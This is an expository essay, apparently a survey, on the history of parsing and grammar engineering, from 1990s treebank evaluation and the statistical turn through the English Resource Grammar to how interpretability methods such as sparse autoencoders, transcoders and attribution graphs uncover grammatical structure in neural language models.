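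Suppose the annotator of "the guard watched the visitor with the camera" decided that the visitor has the camera. Under the toy grammar, the annotated parse has seven brackets: the whole sentence, "the guard", the verb phrase from "watched" to the end, "the visitor with the camera", "the visitor", "with the camera" and "the camera". A parser that assigns the camera to the guard produces six of these, but in place of "the visitor with the camera" it has "watched the visitor", and those two brackets cross. Another parser might assign the camera to the guard with a flat verb phrase, in which the verb, its object and the prepositional phrase are side by side.

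| Parse | Brackets | Matching | Precision | Recall | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor has the camera | 7 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Guard has the camera, toy grammar | 7 | 6 | 86% | 86% | 1 |
| Guard has the camera, flat verb phrase | 6 | 6 | 100% | 86% | 0 |

Both of the lower parses are wrong, yet one has perfect precision and no crossing brackets. Many phrases in a sentence are easy to parse, so these scores can be high even when the parser gets the one difficult decision wrong.

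The measure also favours parsers that share the annotators' habits. If a treebank marks "the old camera" as one phrase, a grammar that groups "old camera" inside it loses precision without making a mistake about English. A parser trained on the treebank learns these habits along with the language. But this bias cannot explain the poor results of the four parsers that IBM tested in 1990, because the researchers graded those results by hand and leniently.

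### Researchers from speech recognition

In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) measured the shift in about 12,500 papers from the ACL's archive. Their program grouped words that tend to occur in the same papers into 100 topics and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic. They averaged these shares by year. The share for probabilistic models began to rise in 1988, while the share for semantics declined steeply from 1978 to 2001.

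They also looked at the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest for probabilistic models and classification. Six were either about speech or by people who had already published on speech recognition, including the groups at IBM and AT&T. But probabilistic work also came from outside speech research, as one of the other four was a progress report on Sampson's own statistical parser.

The share of papers in the archive on speech recognition jumped between 1989 and 1994, the years when DARPA held its Speech and Natural Language Workshop. The jump occurred partly because the archive includes that workshop's papers. Speech recognition then became much less prominent, but the statistical methods remained in use.

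In 2012, Ashton Anderson, Dan McFarland and Dan Jurafsky tracked researchers through much the same archive, using about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors. For each year since 1980, they counted how many people had published in each pair of topics, then grouped years with similar patterns. One of the four periods they found was 1989–1994, when the US government sponsored competitions in extracting facts from messages and answering spoken questions about air travel. These competitions brought new researchers into the field and linked its early topics to the later probabilistic ones. In the same period, authors became much more likely to keep publishing in the field.

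Some established researchers changed their minds at such meetings. Bob Moore, who came from the formal grammar tradition, recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that when he heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure the statistical approach could not be useful. About five years later, he began meeting Jelinek regularly at DARPA and ACL events and gradually came to appreciate the approach.

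Jelinek is best known for a remark about firing linguists, which exists in several versions. The best source is Jelinek himself, who remembered saying "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" at the 1988 workshop in Wayne, according to a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin cited on Wikiquote's page *Fred Jelinek*. The published report does not include the remark, though Palmer and Finin confirm that he spoke there about testing parsers. Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, found that Jelinek's 2004 slides trace it to a talk called "Applying Information Theoretic Methods: Evaluation of Grammar Quality", which may never have appeared in print. The memorial post *very sad news* (2010) says he discussed the remark's origin in a 1996 journal article.

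The 2004 slides accompanied an award lecture by Jelinek, which he published as *Some of my Best Friends are Linguists* (2005). He chose the title partly to correct the impression that he disliked linguists. As a student, he had sat in on Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser stopped him. His remark, as remembered, refers to speech recognition, so it is poor evidence about parsing. IBM's parsing project still depended on a grammarian in 1992.

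### Easier problems, chosen deliberately

Church, too, had changed his mind about statistical methods. Liberman remembers suggesting in the late 1970s that Church add probabilities to a grammar of speech sounds. Church replied with a joke and quoted one of his professors as saying that anyone who needs to count higher than one has made a mistake.

In his 2011 account, Church writes that the field had been "banging its head on big hard challenges", such as links between distant words, and that his generation deliberately turned to simpler tasks it could solve. He does not claim that statistics solved the problems grammarians had been working on. A model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot connect "guards" with "were" in "the guards who watched the visitor were late". But most links are short, and attempts to handle the long ones tended to break more cases than they fixed.

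The statistical approach succeeded more than its supporters had expected. They had founded a small workshop in 1993 because they wanted "a seat at the table", and Church came to regret that the field had little room left for other approaches. Students were learning a lot about machine learning but might never hear of basic results in linguistics. Textbooks left out Pierce and said little about the reasons for Chomsky's objections. Church feared that the next generation would run out of easy problems without knowing what earlier researchers had learned about the hard ones. He suggested that the field might return to rules in the 2010s, but he and Liberman later acknowledged that it had turned to neural networks.

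### Parsers outside the newspaper

Fernando Pereira, who had helped train grammars on bracketed air travel requests in 1992, was more critical in 2017. He argued that the standard tests of the statistical period used narrow kinds of text, such as travel requests and business news, where the same words and patterns recur. Counting works well on such text, but in more varied text many words are too rare for counts to be reliable, and what a counting model has learned about "visitor" does not help it with "tourist". In his view, the choice of tests hid this weakness until neural networks, which generalise better across similar words, overtook counting methods.

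If he was right, parsers trained on newspapers should do much worse on other text. Daniel Gildea tested this in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance* (2001) with a version of Collins's 1997 parser, the *Wall Street Journal* and part of the Brown Corpus:

| Training text | Test text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Journal | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Journal | Brown | 80.3% | 81.0% |
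| Brown | Brown | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Both | Brown | 83.9% | 84.8% |

Testing a newspaper-trained parser on Brown instead of newspaper text increased its error rate by about 40%. Training on Brown recovered roughly three-fifths of the loss, even though the training set was only about half the size. The remaining loss could come from the smaller training set or from Brown being harder to parse. Adding some 40,000 newspaper sentences to the Brown training set raised the score by only about a quarter of a point.

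Gildea also removed the statistics on pairs of words. This made no difference to the score on Brown when the parser was trained on the newspaper, which supports Pereira's view that such counts do not carry over. But removing them also lowered the score on the newspaper itself by less than half a point, so the parser's good score there did not depend much on them either.

Later work showed that much of the loss was avoidable. David McClosky, Eugene Charniak and Mark Johnson reported in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (2006) that Charniak's parser scored an F1 of 89.7% on the *Journal* but 82.9% on Brown. They added a second model to choose among the parser's best candidates, and retrained the parser on its own analyses of a large amount of unannotated news text. Its score on Brown rose to 87.8%, close to the 88.4% they got by training on annotated Brown sentences.

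Web text was harder to analyse. In a 2012 competition that Slav Petrov and Ryan McDonald organised, the best parsers scored only 80–84% on web text, and even part-of-speech labelling was just above 90% accurate.

Pereira was therefore right that the benchmarks made statistical parsers look better than they were, though the results with unannotated text show that the weakness was not entirely inherent. Gildea's and McClosky's experiments did not include a hand-written grammar, so they cannot show that statistical parsers won because of the choice of benchmark. The Alvey grammar found at least one parse for an estimated 20% of sentences in general text, which suggests that the hand-written grammars of the time would still have lost on a broader test.

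### Which causes can be separated

DARPA's joint workshops on speech and language, PARSEVAL and the Linguistic Data Consortium all came after the 1988 labelling results, so none of them started the change. The evidence best supports speech recognition as the source of the methods, since Jelinek's group had been applying statistics to speech at IBM since 1972.

It is harder to determine why statistical methods spread so fast after 1988, because funding, shared tests, annotated text and speech researchers all reached the field within the same few years, often through the same people. Jelinek, for example, led the IBM group, suggested guidelines that the Penn Treebank followed, and helped propose PARSEVAL. Counts of papers and authors cannot separate the effects of these influences.

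The evidence that statistical methods won on merit is strongest in part-of-speech labelling and parsing, where researchers could compare results. It is much weaker in semantics, which had no agreed test when the shift began. The decline of symbolic work on semantics shows that people and money went elsewhere, but it is not evidence that statistical methods had done the same job better.

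## What became of written grammars after 2000

Some researchers kept writing grammars by hand after most of the field turned to statistics. The largest result is the English Resource Grammar, which a group at Stanford University began in 1993 or 1994 (accounts differ) for a project to translate spoken conversations. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) describes it as the formal grammar with the broadest coverage of natural text in any language or theory. Its developers have extended and tested it for three decades, so its record shows how far persistent rule-writing can get.

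It is a feature grammar, like the Alvey grammar, and follows a theory called Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, which puts most of the detail in the lexicon. Each entry has a lexical type that specifies what the word can combine with, and a fairly small set of general rules combines the words into phrases and sentences. Specific types inherit from general ones, so a grammarian can state a constraint once and have it apply to hundreds of words. The grammar also produces a representation of the sentence's meaning with each parse, and software can run the grammar in reverse to generate a sentence from such a representation.

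### The 2004 trial

Until 2004, the developers of the English Resource Grammar worked mainly from conversations about scheduling meetings and emails about online shopping. The grammar had 77 phrase-structure rules and about 10,500 lexical entries. In *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, Baldwin, Bender and colleagues tested it on 20,000 strings drawn at random from the written part of that corpus, a large and varied collection of British English. The grammar could not parse a string if any word other than a name or number was missing from the lexicon.

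| Stage | Share of the previous stage | Strings left |
|---|---|---|
| All strings | – | 20,000 |
| Only known words | 32% | 6,400 |
| At least one parse | 57% | about 3,650 |
| Correct parse among the candidates | 83% | about 3,030 |

Multiplying the three shares gives a correct-parse coverage of about 15% for the whole sample. Any-parse coverage was about 18%.

To find out why the grammar failed on strings with only known words, Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues reworded the strings until they parsed. *Beauty and the Beast* describes a sentence that starts "Always exercise gently to begin with". The grammar rejected even "Always exercise gently" but accepted "Always walk gently", so the lexicon lacked "exercise" as a verb without an object. "Always walk gently to begin with" failed because "to begin with" was missing as a fixed phrase. The rest of the sentence contained two more gaps, in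 the entries for "build up" and "never". Fixing only one of the four gaps would not have made the sentence parse.

They diagnosed 1,190 strings in this way. Missing lexical entries made up 41% of the causes and missing constructions 39%. Fragments, preprocessing errors and the parser's resource limits accounted for 4% each, and the remaining 8% were strings that the grammar was right to reject or that weren't really sentences. As in the Alvey lexicon, many of the lexical gaps were missing uses of words that were already listed. The missing constructions included ordinary ones, such as addressing someone by name.

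The poor result came partly from unfamiliar vocabulary. On new text from domains the developers knew, coverage, the share of items given at least one parse, was usually above 80%. When the developers added the missing words for 300 items from tourism brochures, coverage rose above 90%.

### Twenty more years of rules

By July 2024 the grammar had about 300 syntactic constructions, 1,400 lexical types and 45,000 lexical entries. Flickinger (2024) reports in *Implementing a theory at scale* that the grammar found at least one parse for 95.9% of 1,993 *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Coverage was 97% for sentences of up to 35 words, 83% for those of 36 to 50 words, and about half for the few longer ones.

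This figure counts any parse, correct or not, and the project had already annotated text from the same part of the newspaper, so its developers had been able to find and repair failures there. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026), which the grammar's lead developer co-wrote, reports a fairer test on later text, about 24,000 *New York Times* sentences from the spring of 2025. The grammar parsed 94.8% of them. Half of the failures happened because the parser exceeded its time or memory limit. An average sentence took 12 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of memory, and sentences of 46 to 50 words took 84 seconds and 16 gigabytes.

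The share of sentences that received at least one parse had therefore risen from about 18% in general British text to about 95% in American news. The difference between the two kinds of text is far too small to explain this gain.

Correct-parse coverage rose as well. Flickinger (2018), in *Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution*, compared the 2014 and 2018 versions on 58,000 sentences, counting a sentence only if an annotator had confirmed a correct parse:

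| Text | 2014 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Essay on open-source software | 79% | 93% |
| Wikipedia articles | 80% | 89% |
| Part of the Brown Corpus | 83% | 91% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 88% | 93% |
| Customer emails | 95% | 98% |

Some of the gain came from better annotation software. The older tool showed annotators only the 500 top-ranked parses, which sometimes left out the correct one. The developers had also worked on all of these texts, so the share of sentences that get a correct parse may be lower on new text.

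Adding a rule could still make the grammar accept ungrammatical phrases. The 2014 version had no general rule for compounds that begin with a plural noun, such as "systems analyst", because such a rule would also allow "flowers garden". The developers listed common cases in the lexicon instead. In 2018 they added the general rule, which contributed to the recorded parses of 1,055 sentences, and accepted that the grammar would now allow "flowers garden".

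### Rules that almost never apply

In Redwoods, the developers' own treebank of 114,000 sentences, some rules apply far more often than others. The rule that joins a word to its complement, as in "watched the visitor", applies 557,081 times, while the rule for spelled-out years, as in "two thousand three", applies twice. All 300 constructions occur at least once, but 30 occur fewer than 10 times.

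The constructions added most recently to a grammar like this tend to be rare ones. Flickinger lists four that were new in 2018, including the one in "Summit hike, 20 km". Together they provided a correct parse for at most 159 sentences that had lacked one, less than 0.3% of the 58,000.

In 2024 Flickinger tested the grammar on 14,150 examples from *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, an 1,800-page description of English. It parsed 94.7% of them, but it had no analysis for "The harder the task, the more she relished it" or "Nobody move". The book also has gaps, such as the construction in "The best thing to do is buy a new bicycle", which occurs about once in 3,000 sentences and which the grammar could parse.

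This record fits Sampson's view that the list of constructions never ends. But even with an unfinished list, the grammar produced at least one parse for nearly all newspaper sentences.

### Choosing among thousands of parses

Like earlier grammars with wide coverage, this one allowed far too many parses per sentence. Bender and Emerson (2021) report in *Computational linguistics and grammar engineering* that the 2018 version allowed 21 parses for "My favorite town criers speak clearly" and 35,094 for the opening sentence of a newspaper article about a bone from a Siberian cave.

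Developers first tried to rank parses by giving grammar rules numerical weights, which they set by hand. Emily Bender maintained such weights for a Japanese grammar as part of her job at a company in 2001 and 2002. She had no systematic way to choose them, and any change to the grammar could disrupt them. Bender and Emerson call the system "extremely brittle" and next to impossible to maintain.

The developers of the English grammar turned to a statistical model trained on a treebank, as IBM had done:

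1. The grammar produces all its parses for a sentence.
2. Software finds properties that some of the parses have and others lack, such as whether "with the camera" modifies "watched".
3. An annotator accepts or rejects these properties until one parse remains, or marks the sentence as having no correct parse.
4. A training program learns which properties predict the annotators' choices.

The software stores every decision made in step 3. When the grammar changes, the software applies the old decisions to the new parses, and the annotator only has to resolve the remaining ambiguities. The treebank can therefore stay up to date with the grammar, unlike Bender's hand-set weights.

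A standard model for step 4 gives each property a weight and adds up the weights of the properties that a parse has. If s(T) is the total for parse T, its probability given the sentence S is

P(T | S) = exp(s(T)) ÷ sum of exp(s(T′)) over all parses T′ of S

If a sentence has two parses with totals of 2 and 0.5, for example, the first gets about 82% of the probability. The properties can overlap, so the model can use a rule, a verb's frame and a familiar pair of words such as "town criers" together, without treating them as independent steps in building the parse.

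Ranking still makes many mistakes. In *Scoring Both Directions*, Dan (2026) compared the top-ranked parses from the grammar's 2014 version with the annotators' choices on 998 newspaper sentences. The meaning representation was exactly right for 50.5% of them, even though the ranking model had trained on the same sentences. A single wrong link counted as failure in this test. When Dan scored the individual parts of each representation, the F1 was 91%. Users who need the whole analysis to be right will get it much less often than the coverage figures suggest.

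### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Written grammars are now mainly research tools. *The DELPH-IN Grammary* (Bond and Flickinger, 2026) presents an archive of 23 grammars for 17 languages, built on a shared framework by an international network called DELPH-IN. It recommends the archive for comparing languages, teaching grammar engineering and developing programs that extract meaning. The sessions proposed for DELPH-IN's developers' meeting in July 2025 included ones on detecting grammatical errors and on using grammars to study how small language models learn (DELPH-IN, 2025).

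The parses are useful when a researcher wants to know exactly which constructions a text contains. Gude and colleagues compared news by journalists with news that language models wrote from the same headlines, and found that the journalists used a greater variety of constructions. The newer models wrote longer sentences than the journalists, yet the grammar parsed about 98% of the models' sentences. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) uses the grammars' meaning representations to study what language models learn about noun phrases that describe actions.

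Other researchers combine grammars with neural networks, for example by training a network to reproduce the output of a grammar that took years to write. Bender and Emerson describe a 2017 parser of this kind that was nearly as accurate as the grammar-based one, handled every sentence and ran 70 times faster. A 2018 successor was slightly more accurate than the grammar-based parser.

In another hybrid, the grammar generates candidate sentences and a language model chooses among them. Dan gave meaning representations to two of Anthropic's models and scored their sentences with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference sentence on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.7 alone and 69.6 when it could choose among the grammar's candidates. The stronger Claude Opus 5 gained less from the candidates, rising from 76.3 to 77.0.

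*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the grammar a narrower role. Its grammar covers few constructions but allows only one parse for each, and a language model prepares other sentences for it. Language models may also help write grammar rules. In *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?* (2026), two OpenAI models wrote 120 small grammars, some for a single sentence and others for several at once. Writing a grammar for several sentences is harder because the rules interact.

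### Applications without a parser

Before language models, many programs parsed a sentence first and passed the result to later steps. Bender and Emerson describe a translation system in which one grammar turns the source sentence into a meaning representation, transfer rules convert this into a representation for the target language, and a second grammar generates the translation. If the first grammar finds no parse, the later steps have nothing to work on. Programs that used the English Resource Grammar to find facts in documents had a similar weakness. They missed a lot, though what they found was usually right.

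A language model takes in text and produces text directly. It is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that the same network can then translate, summarize and answer questions without a parser or separate training for each task. By 2024 such models had replaced other methods in almost all of language processing.

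Language models can do without a parser partly because of components called attention heads. For each word, a head weights the earlier words and passes on information from them accordingly. In "the guards who watched the visitor were late", a head could give "guards" a high weight when the model predicts "were", although "visitor" is closer. Training can produce this behaviour if it improves prediction.

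### Grammatical structure inside language models

A network without a parser may still follow grammar. Researchers have tested this by comparing the probabilities a network gives to a correct and an incorrect next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a network that follows the sentence's structure should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

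Millière reviews many such tests. In 2016 Tal Linzen and colleagues tested a recurrent network, an older type of language model, on sentences from Wikipedia. It rated the wrong verb form as more likely in about 7% of cases, and did much worse than chance when four misleading nouns came between subject and verb. In 2019 Yoav Goldberg found that BERT, an early transformer, was nearly perfect on the same task, with no noticeable decline when there were several misleading nouns.

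The models could have relied on familiar word combinations, since keys are often on tables. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested this by replacing the content words with random ones, which left the sentences grammatical but meaningless. Even recurrent networks lost only a little accuracy on these sentences.

Early models did worse on broader tests. The BLiMP benchmark contains 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, picked the acceptable one in 81.5% of pairs, compared with an estimated 88.6% for an individual person. It performed at chance on sentences like "The king promised the queen to defend himself", because it tended to match the pronoun to the nearest noun. Later models rarely make grammatical mistakes in their own writing.

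*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) used a harder test, a family of rare constructions that includes "let alone". Small models handled the form correctly but failed completely on the meaning, while models with more than about 400 million weights generally succeeded on both.

A model's description of a sentence's grammar reveals little about how it processes the sentence. When Dan had Claude Opus 5 write the grammar's meaning representations, it got only 1.4% exactly right. It usually included the right words but used the wrong technical names for their meanings or attached their arguments wrongly, which shows that it had not mastered the grammar's notation. Millière makes the related point that asking models whether a sentence is grammatical can underestimate the knowledge of grammar that their word probabilities show.

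These tests measure only outputs. To look inside a network, researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to read a property such as part of speech from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can test whether the network uses it.

*LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) gives an example from a translation network that Anthony Bau and colleagues studied in 2019. The network translated "the interested parties" into Spanish as "las partes interesadas", which is feminine. When the researchers changed one neuron's activation, the translation became "los partidos interesados", in which every word is masculine and the noun means political parties. The neuron therefore affected gender across the whole phrase, which remained grammatical.

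Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà found that the same circuit in Google's Gemma 2B handles subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish. Together, these results are good evidence that networks represent some grammatical properties and use them. But they cover individual properties and don't provide a list of rules like the English Resource Grammar.

### Have symbols returned?

Boleda argues that language models combine symbolic processing with distributed processing, which spreads information over many units that each help to represent other things too. Boleda calls a mechanism near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in handling one linguistic construct, and counts the gender neuron and the agreement circuit as examples.

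A network can produce such mechanisms because some of its functions behave like switches for some inputs. For example, the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises gradually from 0.27 at x = −1 to 0.73 at x = 1, so it can represent matters of degree between those points. It is about 0.002 at x = −6 and about 0.998 at x = 6, so with inputs that large it works almost like a yes-or-no switch.

Boleda thinks that language needs both kinds of processing. The distinction between English verbs and prepositions is sharp, because only verbs have past tenses. But "frightened" in "the frightened child" can be an adjective or a form of a verb, and either "is" or "are" can follow "a group of students".

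*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) treats symbols as a way to describe the problem that a system solves, and not necessarily the process by which it solves it. This distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. A grammar can describe the problem well even if nothing in the system applies its rules, much as aerodynamics explains why birds can fly without describing feathers and muscles. The paper is mainly about the human mind, and it argues that people's ability to combine words in new ways is no longer strong evidence for symbolic processes in the mind, because neural networks can do it too. In one study, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data.

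Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks carry out symbolic processes internally, but suspect that networks fall somewhere between having a full symbolic system and having none. One of their examples is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit finds the names, rules out the repeated one and copies the other. Researchers have found parts of it at work in other tasks, as one would expect of reusable symbolic operations. But Griffiths and colleagues also report that the circuit breaks down when the sentence's syntax changes slightly, whereas a rule about indirect objects should still work.

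The evidence supports Boleda's claim mainly because the claim is modest. A small part of a network can count as near-symbolic even if other parts do the same job, and Boleda concedes that the definition is fuzzy. One study found that about 90% of the attention heads in a small version of GPT-2 had several unrelated functions. When researchers disabled heads in the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary, backup heads partly replaced them. A reviewer of Boleda's paper objected that nobody had shown how such local mechanisms could scale up to general rules, and Boleda replied that there was only tentative evidence so far.

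Boleda concludes that interpretability researchers can extract symbolic descriptions of particular phenomena but should not expect to reduce a whole language model to a symbolic system. Understanding the whole model would take methods that also handle its distributed processing, and Boleda knew of none in 2025.

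## How researchers reduce a network to a sparse causal model

In the 1990s, some researchers reduced whole recurrent networks to grammars. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a limited number of separate states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. Such an automaton is equivalent to a simple grammar, so extracting an automaton from a network is grammar induction from a trained network instead of a text.

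### Automata from recurrent networks

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. One of their languages contained every string without three 0s in a row. An automaton for it needs only four states: one for strings that don't end in 0, one each for strings that end in one or two 0s, and one for strings that have already broken the rule. The states of a trained network tended to fall into clusters, and Omlin and Giles supposed that each cluster did the job of one state in an automaton. Their program looked for these clusters as follows:

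1. Divide the range of each neuron into q equal intervals. Two neurons and q = 3 give nine boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial state, feed it a 0 or a 1, and note which box each symbol leads to.
3. Do the same from every new box until no more appear. Each visited box becomes a state of the automaton.
4. Merge any states that treat all further input alike.

In their worked example, the network visited six of the nine boxes before the program ran out of new ones.

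An extracted automaton could be more accurate than its network. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. From each network they extracted several automata with different values of q, and kept the smallest one that fitted the training strings. The average error rates on test strings were:

| Length of test strings | Networks | Extracted automata |
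|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% |
| 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% |

Unlike an automaton's state, a network's state can drift during a long string until it lands in the wrong cluster. The automaton therefore described the language better than it described the network, and it was little help in predicting the network's mistakes. Extraction also could not make up for what a network had failed to learn. With only 100 training strings, the networks and the automata extracted from them were both wrong on about 38% of the shorter test strings.

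The number of boxes is q raised to the number of neurons. With two intervals each, eight neurons give 256 boxes and fifty neurons give about a million billion. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried the method on networks with at least fifty neurons. It did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states.

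Their own method used L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning from queries. Gold's learners only received sentences, but L* can query whether a string belongs to the language. It can also propose an automaton and request a string on which the proposal is wrong. Running the network on a string answers the first kind of query. For the second kind, the program compares the proposal with a coarse division of the network's states, and when the two differ on a string, it runs the network on that string. If the proposal was wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. Otherwise the division was too coarse, and the program splits one of its regions.

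Weiss and colleagues' method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random automata and recovered exactly the original language in 36 cases.

They had less success with nested brackets, which no finite automaton can handle to unlimited depth. Each counterexample extended the L* automaton by only one level of nesting, and it had reached depth eight when time ran out. Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, yet the method soon found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". After 400 seconds the method had still not produced a useful automaton. Its last complete proposal had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could represent what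 this network had learned. Extraction worked when a network had learned a simple language cleanly, which a near-perfect test score did not guarantee.

### The ambition since 2020

Later researchers started from a network's parts rather than expecting the whole network to behave like one small automaton. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that the basic units of a network are features, which correspond to directions in its activations. (These are unrelated to grammatical features such as number and case.) The second is that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

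Their best-supported example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next one started. They could also read the weights as a method for detecting curves. When they set all the weights by hand according to that method, the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the field's "North Star" as an object with understandable units and connections that hold for every input, which would be the equivalent of a grammar. They acknowledge that their own method produces a graph for only one prompt at a time, which is closer to a parse.

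### Why a neuron is not a symbol

Researchers can't simply treat each neuron as a symbol and read the weights as rules, because one neuron can respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

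The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that involves several neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three properties of a text, namely whether it mentions Texas, is in the past tense, and contains computer code. The network can use three equally spaced directions, with (1, 0) for Texas, (−0.5, 0.87) for past tense and (−0.5, −0.87) for code. To read out a property, a later layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that property's direction and adds the results.

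| Properties present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Texas read-out | Past-tense read-out | Code read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Past tense | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Code | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Texas and past tense | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer ignores negative values, it recovers any single property perfectly. When two properties occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out. The arrangement works well as long as few properties occur at once. But neuron 1 has the value −0.5 for both past tense and code, so no single name for it would be correct.

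### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. It is a small auxiliary network that turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those features:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b)

x̂ = W₂f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimise

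‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every active feature, and the researcher chooses λ to set the price.

In the example with two neurons, a past-tense text gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains the three true directions needs one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary whose directions follow the individual neurons needs two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, so the lower penalty favours the true directions. After training, researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

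Chen's score for induced grammars also combined measures of fit and simplicity, but it penalized every rule in the grammar. A sparse autoencoder is penalized only for the features active on the current input, so its dictionary can have millions of entries without a larger penalty. Rare properties can therefore have their own features if the dictionary is large enough and the training text contains enough examples, but the full description can be far too long for anyone to read.

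### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. In a transformer, attention heads move information between words, and blocks of neurons called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each word. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can replace the MLP with it.

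*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) inserted similar modules into GPT-2 Small to calculate exactly how one feature affects another. Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature receives input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Networks often strengthen the same information across several layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one feature instead of the several that separate transcoders would need.

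Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

The first sum runs over the layers and compares each MLP's true output y with the transcoder's prediction ŷ. The second sum, the penalty, runs over all features, where a is a feature's activation, d is the list of numbers through which it affects later layers, and c is a constant. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

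The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion weights, would take about 3,800 hours to train on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI.

### Attribution graphs

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the network becomes a replacement model, which only approximates the original. To study one prompt, the researchers add the difference between the two back in as fixed numbers, called error nodes. They also freeze the attention heads' weightings at the values they had on that prompt. The output then matches the original exactly, and each feature's input becomes a simple sum:

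input to a feature = Σ (activation of an earlier node × weight of the connection)

Each term is an edge of the attribution graph. The nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible next words. The graph shows what information attention moved from one word to another, but not why, because the researchers held the attention patterns fixed.

About a hundred features are active at each word, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning program first ignores the edges' signs and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

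A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the next word "Austin" gets 50% of its input from a feature called "say Austin", 20% from "Texas" and 30% from many minor features. "Say Austin" in turn gets 40% from "Texas", 30% from "say a capital" and 30% from minor features. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out everything further back.

| Node | Direct influence on "Austin" | Through "say Austin" | Total |
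|---|---|---|---|
| "Say Austin" | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| "Texas" | 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "Say a capital" | 0 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All minor features | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.45 |

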